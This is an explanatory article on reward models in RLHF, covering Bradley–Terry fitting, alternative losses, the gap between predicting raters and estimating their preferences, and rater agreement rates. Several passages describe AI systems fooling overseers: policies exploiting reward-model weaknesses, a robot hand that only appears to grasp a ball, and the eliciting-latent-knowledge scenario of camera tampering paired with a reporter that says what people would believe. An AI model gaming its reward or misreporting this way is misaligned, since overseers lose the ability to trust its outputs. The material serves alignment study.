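# Reward models as supervised imitations of human raters

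## What is a reward model, and how is it fitted to raters' choices?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the response. Developers fit it to the judgements of raters, people paid or asked to evaluate AI outputs, and then use it to score outputs that nobody has read. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turned language models, networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, into assistants that follow instructions. RLHF uses far more responses than people could grade, so the reward model grades them by predicting what raters would have chosen.

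### From one click to a trained system

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to many different language models. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered with just a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

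A dataset stores this comparison as a prompt, two responses and a preference label that marks one of them. GPT-4's answer names the right man (Zuma left office in 2018), but it is also longer, is written in full sentences and includes a warning about its own limits. The label doesn't record which of these influenced the rater's choice.

Developers usually use such labels in the three steps that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. First, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these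 rankings. Third, the reward model scored new responses to about 31,000 prompts, without any human labels, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from the fine-tuned GPT-3. They replaced its last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The pretrained network underneath is the reward model's base model. They kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters even when using it to train a system with 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. Each ranking covered between four and nine responses, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because one response could appear in as many as eight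 pairs and the network was trained on it too often. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step prevented this.

The system that writes the responses is the policy. In the last step it receives a prompt, writes a response, gets a score, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score is not quite the whole of what the policy maximizes. Leaving out an optional term for ordinary text prediction, the objective is the average, over prompts x and the policy's own responses y, of

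r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the fine-tuned starting model writes it. The logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), averaged over the policy's responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better.

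This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β), which is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either answer about the South African president, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.0. With β = 1, the policy should give the better-scored answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1. The developer picks β, and when it is small, a modest difference in score can almost entirely determine which answer the policy gives.

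The developer can also repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's responses and fitting a new reward model to them. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were still of responses from models trained only to imitate the contractors' answers.

### Where the design came from

Researchers were fitting models to people's judgments, and using the models in place of those people, before language models made the idea famous. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had people train a program to play Tetris by sending it signals of approval or disapproval after its moves. A linear model predicted the signal from how a move would change features of the board. After each signal, every weight changed by a small step size times the prediction error (the signal given minus the signal predicted) times the change in that weight's feature. The program then chose the move with the highest predicted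 approval. Training did not use the game's score; in the paper's words, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct."

The program learned quickly. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, when the other learning methods in the comparison had managed five or none. It did not improve after that, while the best of the methods that learned from the game itself cleared more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games.

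A TAMER trainer judges one move at a time. The switch to comparisons came in 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from statements that one behaviour is better than another (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. Later authors commonly cite this work as the origin of RLHF, though it used the term preference-based reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2019, for continuing text in a given style and for summarising. Comparisons suit language well because most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

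Developers no longer rely only on learned reward models. Where a program can check the result, as with many problems in mathematics and code, they can reward correct answers directly, and Liu and colleagues list such verifiable rewards among the extensions of RLHF. For responses that no program can check, developers still commonly use learned scores to train policies and for best-of-n selection, in which a system draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discusses these scoring networks alongside a newer family, generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a judgment. The paper still describes the Bradley–Terry loss function as a standard component of networks that output only a score.

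### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952, as a way to turn the results of paired contests into a strength for each contestant. Give contestant i a strength r_i. The probability that i beats j is then

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its only input here is the gap between the two strengths. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the gap equals the logarithm of the odds.

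Applying the model to responses instead of players requires an explanation of why raters' choices vary. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) offer one in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that every response has a fixed utility, and that each rater adds a personal bias to each of the two utilities and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across raters, the result is exactly the formula above. A normal distribution instead gives a similar model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927. The same formula also follows if the utilities stay fixed and the randomness is in each individual judgement. A good fit therefore does not show whether choices vary because raters disagree with one another or because each rater is inconsistent.

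A more practical difficulty in moving from sport to text is that each response is compared too few times. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by people's votes, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models in the data that Sun and colleagues cite. That is about 26,000 comparisons per model, which is plenty to estimate each model's strength. In a preference dataset, a response is typically compared with only one other response, once. N responses then give N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate strength for each response. Even if those strengths could be estimated, they wouldn't help with a response that had not yet been compared. Sports statisticians have the same problem with a new team, and they solve it by predicting strength from features such as the line-up or the budget. A reward model does this with features of the text, which the base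 model supplies.

The fit itself is ordinary maximum likelihood: choose the network's parameters so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. For a pair in which the rater chose response w and rejected response l, the model gives that outcome the probability σ(r_w − r_l). If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign and averaging gives a loss to minimize:

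loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4's answer 1.0 and the bare name 0.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose GPT-4's answer 73% of the time. The loss on this pair is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chooses GPT-4's answer, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chooses the bare name.

Widening the gap lowers the loss on every pair the model gets right and raises it on every pair it gets wrong. If raters split 73 to 27 on a large number of similar pairs, the average loss is 0.69 with a gap of zero, 0.58 with a gap of 1.0, and 0.86 with a gap of 3.0, which amounts to predicting 95% agreement. The loss is lowest when the predicted share matches the actual one, so the size of a score gap, as well as its sign, carries information about how often raters agree.

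If the score is a weighted sum of features, r = η · φ(x, y), the gap between the two scores is η · (φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l)). Fitting the reward model is then logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the difference between two feature vectors. Liu and colleagues write it in this form. The features are the numbers in the base model's last internal layer, which has 4,096 of them in a model such as LLaMA 7B. In practice, training usually adjusts the base model too, so the features change along with the weights, but the score is still a weighted sum of the features.

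The learning rule is close to the one in the Tetris program. Each comparison changes the weights by the product of a small step size, the difference between the two feature vectors, and one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The higher that probability was, the less the weights change. When the two scores differ by 1.0, the last factor is 0.27 if the rater picks the higher-scored option and 0.73 if the rater picks the other.

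Suppose the network had just three features: whether the answer names the right person, whether it is in full sentences, and whether it includes a caveat. GPT-4's answer has all three and the bare name has none. With all weights at zero, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. Training on the rater's choice of GPT-4's answer then raises all three weights by the same amount, so a caveat adds as much to the score as naming the right person. Only other comparisons can make the weights differ, such as one between a correct answer without a caveat and a wrong answer with one. If the model were trained only on this first pair, the fit would never converge, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows.

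### Only differences count

Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the difference between them, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt still can't detect it. The data therefore identify only differences between rewards within a prompt.

Because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted them all so that the demonstration answers the contractors wrote averaged zero. This doesn't change which policy maximizes the training objective, because the shift adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. The same is true of a shift that varies only with the prompt, since the objective averages over prompts.

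It is a mistake to read the scores as grades. If a poem scores 2.3 and a piece of tax advice scores 1.1, that does not show that the poem is better, because raters never compared the two. The relation between the scores depends on how the network happens to generalize. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* similarly argues that when scores reflect only relative preference, it is hard to set a threshold above which a response counts as good enough.

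One remedy is to collect comparisons across prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that mixing prompts also gives better labels. Two responses from one model to one prompt tend to be similar in quality and so hard to tell apart, while responses to different prompts differ more on average. In their calculation, which assumes that quality follows a bell curve, a rater who labels 67% of pairs correctly would reach 84% if the variance of quality among responses were ten times as large. In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better, especially when the two answers to one prompt were close in quality. However, the labels in these experiments came from another reward model, which can score any response. A person might not be able to compare a poem with a piece of tax advice consistently.

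### Other losses

Direct preference optimization (Rafailov et al., 2023) fits the same likelihood without a separate reward model. It uses the policy's scaled log-probability ratio, β log(π/π₀), as the score. Other methods keep the separate reward model but change what it predicts.

The simplest method is plain classification, which ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The classifier's log odds then serve as the score. Sun and colleagues point out that this estimates the probability that a response wins against whichever responses it is paired with, rather than the probability that it beats a particular one. A response paired only with weak ones will therefore score highly. However, the method works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including those based on decision trees, which do not fit easily into the Bradley–Terry set-up.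 The level of the scores is also no longer arbitrary, since zero means an even chance of being chosen. The scores still do not measure absolute quality, because every prompt contributes one chosen and one rejected response, however good or bad both were.

A reward model can also be fitted by regression, using marks as labels. Raters mark each response on a scale, often of five points, and the network learns to predict the mark by minimising the squared error. TAMER takes this approach, which follows from the form of the feedback. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, class modelling numerical feedback as regression and modelling categorical feedback as classification. If raters use the scale consistently, a score means the same thing for every prompt. But marks are too coarse to capture some preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues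 (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters both mark and compare the same responses. When two responses had equal marks for helpfulness, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The strength of a preference is a middle option between a bare choice and a full mark. The raters in that study had to say whether one response was slightly better (m = 1), better (m = 2) or much better (m = 3) than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could declare both responses invalid. There are two obvious ways to use these strengths. The margin loss, which Wang and colleagues take from Meta's Llama 2 work, subtracts m from the score gap before applying the logistic function, so a "much better" pair with a gap of 3 has the same loss as a pair with a gap of 0 under the ordinary loss. Their own scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which has the same effect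 as showing the network a "much better" pair three times.

The table gives each loss for a pair of responses with scores 1.0 and 0.0, where the rater chose the first, and again with 100 added to both scores. For the losses that use strength of preference, the rater said "much better". For regression, the rater gave the responses marks of 3 and 1.

| Loss | What the label is | Scores 1.0 and 0.0 | Scores 101 and 100 |
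|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | a choice | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin | a choice and its strength | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Scaled | a choice and its strength | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Classification | "chosen" or "rejected", for each response | 1.01 | 100 |
| Regression | a mark for each response | 5 | 19,405 |

It is hard to tell from most published results which of these losses works best, because they need different labels and the datasets rarely match. Wang and colleagues therefore collected both marks and comparisons for the same prompts and responses. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model with each loss and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. Ordinary Bradley–Terry and the margin version both reached 91.5%, the scaled version 92.7%, and regression on helpfulness marks 93.0%. Training the regression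 model further with the scaled loss gave 93.7%.

The differences are small and do not all favor the same method. Regression scored higher than ordinary Bradley–Terry on the harder chat questions (84.2% to 80.3%) but lower on reasoning tasks (95.8% to 97.9%). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known data contamination, meaning that test material has ended up in training data. The comparison does support the claim that strength and marks hold some information that a bare choice lacks, and that using both kinds of label helped more than using either alone.

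### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, not predict how often raters choose one over another. Under their condition, which they call order consistency, a response that is truly better than another always gets a higher score. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this condition. In an earlier follow-up to the Tetris work, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) similarly observed that a learned model need not reproduce the trainer's feedback function. If it ranks the available actions the same way, a program that always takes the top-ranked action will behave identically.

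Only the order of the scores matters for best-of-n selection, because the highest score stays highest under any increasing transformation. Order is less clearly enough when a policy is trained under a KL penalty. For example, if three answers start out equally likely and score 0, 1 and 2, the ideal policy with β = 1 gives the best one 67% of the time. If the scores are 0, 1 and 10 instead, the order is the same, but the ideal policy gives the best answer 99.98% of the time. A developer can offset a uniform stretch of the scores by changing β, but not a change that widens some gaps and leaves others as they were.

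The other difficulty is that nobody observes the true order, only labels that are sometimes wrong. Sun and colleagues assume that raters err more often when two responses are closer in quality, and prove that a model that agrees closely enough with the labels must also agree with the true order on most pairs. The conditions are strict. If each of the theorem's three small constants is set to 0.05, the model must match 99.75% of the labels, and on 95% of pairs the rater must have at least a 97% chance of picking the truly better response. The theorem then guarantees that the model orders at least 70% of pairs correctly. Real preference labels contain far more errors than these conditions allow, so evidence that reward models order responses correctly has to come from experiments.

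The experiments comprised more than 12,000 runs, using three open language models, each with and without fine-tuning, and two public sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. To control the error rate in the labels, the team replaced human raters with existing reward models, which they called golden, and treated those models' scores as the truth. They generated labels in which the chance of a correct choice was σ(β · Δr), where Δr is the true difference in score and β now stands for the rater's skill. Varying β between 0.5 and 10 produced datasets of 40,000 labels with between 5% and 38% of them wrong. On each dataset they fitted a Bradley–Terry model and two classifiers, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. For each new prompt, each fitted model then picked the response it scored highest out of 500, and the golden model scored the pick.

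Bradley–Terry performed best only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. As errors became more common, all the methods got worse, but the classifiers declined less. They also performed better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels, with the rater's skill held at a medium level.

The result is odd because the Bradley–Terry formula itself, with all scores multiplied by β, generated the errors, so wrong assumptions about raters cannot explain why the method did worse. A more likely reason is that estimating a probability for every pair is a harder statistical task than sorting responses into winners and losers, and 40,000 noisy labels are too few for the extra precision to help. The experiment does not show that developers are wrong to use Bradley–Terry. All its models worked on fixed features from a language model of at most 8 billion parameters, whereas developers usually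 train the whole network. It also tested selection from 500 responses, where only the order of the scores matters. It did not test reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

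## In what sense is a reward model an imitation?

A reward model imitates its raters because developers train it to predict their verdicts. Its training target is the preference label, and the dataset contains no other information about how good the responses are, such as an answer key or a record of whether the rater checked the facts.

The next premise is that the loss is lowest when the predicted share of choices matches the actual one, as in the earlier example of a 73–27 split. To see that this holds for any split, suppose that a share q of raters would choose response A over response B, and that the model predicts this choice with probability p. The Bradley–Terry loss is a form of cross-entropy, the standard penalty for predicted probabilities. Its average over raters, and the slope of that average, are

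L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

L′(p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest only at p = q. Neither line depends on whether A is really the better response.

A perfectly trained reward model, with enough labels and a flexible enough network, reproduces the raters' verdicts, right or wrong. Suppose 70% of raters choose a fluent answer with a wrong date over a plain answer with the right one. A model that predicts this 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that predicts 70% will choose the answer with the right date has a loss of 0.95. A model trained on marks also reproduces the raters' judgments, because squared error is lowest when it predicts their average mark.

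A reward model can match its raters as closely as the data allow, except that a single score per response can't represent circular preferences. If raters choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by 70 to 30, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) notes that developers train reward models to agree as often as possible with labels held out from training. In a remark that Willison (2024) reposted, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He said it gives high scores to what raters seem to like and doesn't measure whether a problem has been solved.

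### Prediction error and judgement error

True quality is how good a response is by a standard that does not depend on the rater's verdict, such as whether a proof is valid or a program runs. Some responses have no such standard. If people disagree about whether a joke is funny, perhaps nobody is mistaken. Where the standard exists, a score can differ from true quality in two ways.

Prediction error is the gap between the reward model's score and what raters would say. The three-feature model from the example about the South African president gave equal weight to the right name, full sentences and a caveat. If it compares the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa" with a well-written, carefully hedged answer that names Jacob Zuma, it scores the wrong answer higher, because that answer has two of the three features and the right one has only one. Raters who know who the president is would mostly choose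 the right name, so the model has mispredicted them. Training on more comparisons of this kind would correct the error.

Judgement error is the gap between what raters say and true quality. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos of its attempts sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked like a grasp. A reward model that predicted these evaluators perfectly would have zero prediction error but would still give the false grasp a high score.

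More labels from the same evaluators reduce the prediction error but not the judgement error. Testing the model on held-out labels doesn't reveal the judgement error, because those labels contain the same mistakes.

### Copying verdicts instead of actions

In the first stage of InstructGPT's training, the network learned to write answers like the ones its contractors wrote. A perfect imitation of those answers would be about as good as the contractors' own writing. A reward model imitates the contractors' judgments instead, so a perfect one isn't limited by how well they write and can pick out answers that none of them could have written.

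A rater may be unable to write a good proof of a theorem but still reliably tell which of two proofs is better. If a language model produces a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is over 99%, and a reward model that faithfully copies the rater's judgement will find it. Reinforcement learning can then make such proofs more common. But the reward model still applies the rater's standard, so if the rater can't tell a valid proof from one that only looks valid, the reward model can't either, and both kinds will be selected.

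The example depends on judging being easier than doing. Leike, Krueger and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and expect it to hold for many tasks but not all. It fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer takes as much knowledge as giving it. They argue that it holds again if the user also wants an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

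It also matters whether the rater judges outcomes or individual moves. A person who grades outcomes doesn't need to know which moves caused them, because the learning algorithm determines that. Grading the moves themselves requires a fairly good idea of how to play, and Leike and colleagues expect that training on such feedback typically won't lead to strongly superhuman results. They cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. A rater might well have marked the move down, but would still have counted the win if grading finished games. This may partly explain why the Tetris program in *TAMER*, whose trainers approved or disapproved of each move, stopped improving so early.

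Early experiments showed that a policy trained with a reward model can outperform the people it learned from, though it often doesn't. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by spending about an hour comparing video clips one or two seconds long. They could recognise a backflip but would have struggled to demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations to train a program on nine Atari games without showing it the score. In seven of the games, the program beat one that only imitated the demonstrations, and in two its play was strictly superhuman.

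A reward model's only information about what people prefer comes from its training labels and its base model, so it is puzzling that training a policy through one works better than fitting the policy directly to the same labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing the data through a reward model can only lose information. Of the explanations they examined, they found the most support for one based on the gap between generating and verifying. When a good reward model is simpler than a good policy, it is easier to learn from a limited set of labels. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. On this account, the gain comes from an easier search rather than better knowledge of what counts as good.

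### The score as an estimate of a hidden preference

Statisticians often describe the same procedure as estimation. In Liu and colleagues' account, every response has an unobserved reward that measures its quality for the prompt, and preference labels are noisy evidence of that reward. The reward model's score is an estimate of it. On this view, a rater's mistake is a measurement error that training should average out rather than copy.

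Treating ratings as imperfect evidence of a hidden preference is sensible, because raters do get tired and misclick. Most developers also hope the reward model captures that preference, since they want a system that gives people what they value, not one that reproduces their mistakes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues put both readings in one sentence, saying that the reward estimate can serve as a "preference-predictor" if one views it as a hidden factor that explains people's judgements. The formula, the loss and the fitted scores are identical on both readings, so no label can be evidence for one over the other. The readings differ in what counts as failure. A model that learns that raters prefer the fluent answer with the wrong date has succeeded as a predictor, but if raters really want correct dates, it has failed as an estimate of their preference.

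To read the score as an estimate of preference, one has to assume several things about raters that prediction doesn't require:

- Raters have a stable preference for the labels to reveal.
- A known formula links the preference to the choice.
- Mistakes are scattered rather than systematic, so that raters choose the response they value more in over half of cases.

Different formulas for turning scores into choice probabilities can predict the same choices with different score gaps. Suppose raters choose A over B 90% of the time. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, A's score must be 2.2 higher than B's. Christiano, Leike and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, because people keep making some mistakes even when one option is far better. With that assumption, the gap must be 2.8.

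A formula also has to specify what the preference is based on. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two possibilities for clips of behaviour. The usual one is partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. The other is regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a door. In one clip it takes three steps towards the door, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The regret model predicts that they will tend to choose the clip in which the robot approaches the door, as most people surely would. The paper found that the regret model predicted real people's choices better and led to policies that matched their preferences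 better. It also proves that if people do choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function equivalent to theirs. The partial-return model lacks this guarantee in several settings.

A better formula can narrow the range of explanations, but behaviour alone can't narrow it to one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour. More observation doesn't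 help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Choosing a label is behaviour too, so the result applies to raters. Four explanations equally predict that a rater will pick the fluent answer with the wrong date. The rater may want accuracy but be misled by good writing, want good writing and judge it correctly, dislike good writing and get every choice backwards, or have no preference and click out of habit.

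Choosing the simplest of these explanations would not rule out the ones that sound absurd, and most of the paper shows why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length, so a person with ordinary wants and biases is about as simple to describe as one who wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it. The simplest descriptions include a person who wants nothing and a person who wants exactly what they do. A realistic description is longer because it has to specify when and how strongly each bias acts.

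*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concludes that inferring people's preferences from their behavior requires normative assumptions, which cannot come from observation alone. The Bradley–Terry model makes one such assumption, that people tend to choose what they value more. This rules out a rater who tends to choose what they value less, but it also turns a systematic mistake into a preference. If 70% of raters choose the wrong date, the model estimates that raters prefer it.

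The theorem still allows preferences to be known. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree, which suggests that they share the right kind of assumptions. A developer who knows that the raters had no time to look up dates has good reason to treat their choice as a mistake. But that knowledge comes from outside the labels, and standard training does not use it.

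### Labels also depend on beliefs

Raters' beliefs about a system can change their labels even if their goals stay the same. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly and worse for one that sometimes swerves. Two raters who both want a quick and safe journey may choose differently if they disagree about how well the car will drive after training. In the paper's preference model, a rater values each action by how well the journey would go if the car took over afterwards and drove as the rater expects.

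In an experiment using videos from a driving simulator, participants were randomly assigned to watch a car that drove well, one that drifted across lanes and crashed, or no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

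The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. After attention checks and random removals to equalize the groups, the analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 participants. It used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The videos could have affected confidence as well as choices, so this filter might account for some of the difference. The study supports the claim that beliefs can shift labels, at least for driving, but it gives little idea of how much they shift them when people compare a chatbot's answers.

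Raters who assume a perfect system can give labels that lead to better or worse results than labels based on its actual error rate. In a simulation by the same team, an agent learned to cross a grid with cliffs while random noise replaced its chosen move with a fixed probability. When that probability was 50%, labels based on perfect execution led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the actual noise. At 10% noise, the labels based on perfect execution did better, with an average return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

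Lang and Forré look instead at beliefs about what the system has already done. Their model calculates the worth of a behaviour by multiplying how strongly each feature is present by how much the rater values it, then adding the results. The rater's feedback is calculated the same way, except that it uses how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. The evaluators of the robot hand valued grasping and believed they saw it, so they approved. A developer who knew what they believed could count their approval in favour of grasping rather than holding a hand in front of a ball.

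The correction doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose raters believe that an answer is correct exactly when it sounds careful. Their feedback then reveals only the combined value of sounding careful and being correct, so it can't be used to work out the value of an answer that sounds careful but is wrong. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the raters' beliefs vary enough to linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur. They accept that nobody can write down a rater's beliefs exactly, and suggest building an approximate version from the internal representations of large AI models. They have not yet tested this proposal.

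### What is so, and what a person would believe

A model could in principle represent facts its raters don't know and still answer as they would. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this possibility with a thought experiment about a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera would show if the system carried out a given plan, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the picture doesn't show it.

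The obvious way to extract this information is to add a second output, a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. Developers would train it on people's answers in cases simple enough for people to be sure. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the forecast video. If people's answers in training are always right, the two reporters agree on every training case and have the same loss. If the system has tampered with the camera and the diamond is gone, the translator reports that it is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

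If people make even one mistake in the training answers, the simulator gets the lower loss because it can copy the mistake. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an earlier article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, traces the problem to where labels come from. A strawberry grows on a farm, one user puts it on a pedestal, and another user sees it and classifies it. The label comes at the end of this chain, so the best possible predictor of the label has to account for both the strawberry and the person who labels it.

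A reward model's labels come from people in the same way, and they contain many mistakes, so the simulator would get a lower loss than the translator. That doesn't establish that real reward models contain a simulation of a rater, because Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, regardless of how likely it is. They also note that a network might have a built-in tendency to learn the translator, in which case a small number of errors would do no harm. If 10,000 examples were enough to learn it, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, but preference labels have a much higher error rate than that.

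One of their suggested remedies is to stop rewarding the reporter for exactly matching a person's answer. Developers would compare its answer with an alternative and penalize it only if a person is confident that it is clearly worse. Arbitrary features of human answers would then no longer give the simulator an advantage. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did something slightly similar in 2017, when they let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data.

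Leaving out doubtful cases doesn't remove confident mistakes, such as approving the false grasp. To catch these, Christiano, Cotra and Xu propose training an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong, so that the person withholds judgement instead of giving a false label. They expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and what people will think.

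## How well does a reward model predict its raters?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the rater's chosen response higher. Random guessing would get 50%, and no model can reach 100% because two raters often disagree about the same pair and the model can match only one of them. Researchers therefore compare a model's accuracy with how often raters agree with each other.

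### How often raters agree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked raters to pick the story continuation with the most positive tone out of four in one task, and the best of four summaries of a Reddit post in another. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the raters, hired through the company Scale AI, 38% of the time on tone and 46% on summaries. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

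A year later, an overlapping team returned to the Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They showed raters only two summaries at a time and supervised them much more closely. New raters practised on pairs the researchers had already judged, and the team dismissed the worst performers. Excluding pairs where someone had no preference, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other about 72% of the time over the whole training set. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the raters who supplied the training labels.

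Rates from two-way and four-way choices are not directly comparable, so the last column of the table rescales each rate so that guessing is 0% and full agreement is 100%, assuming people pick every position equally often.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Distance from guessing to full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | researchers with each other | 4 | 60% | 47% |
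| Ziegler and colleagues | researchers with raters, tone | 4 | 38% | 17% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | researchers with raters, summaries | 4 | 46% | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with raters | 2 | 73% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | raters with each other | 2 | 72% | 44% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | raters with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 45% |

On this scale, the 2020 raters agreed with the researchers about as well as the 2019 researchers agreed with each other. Closer supervision seems to have taught raters the researchers' standard, but it did not make the task less ambiguous. On a subset of pairs, researchers in the 2020 project still agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the pairs, so at least some of the disagreement was not a fixed difference in taste.

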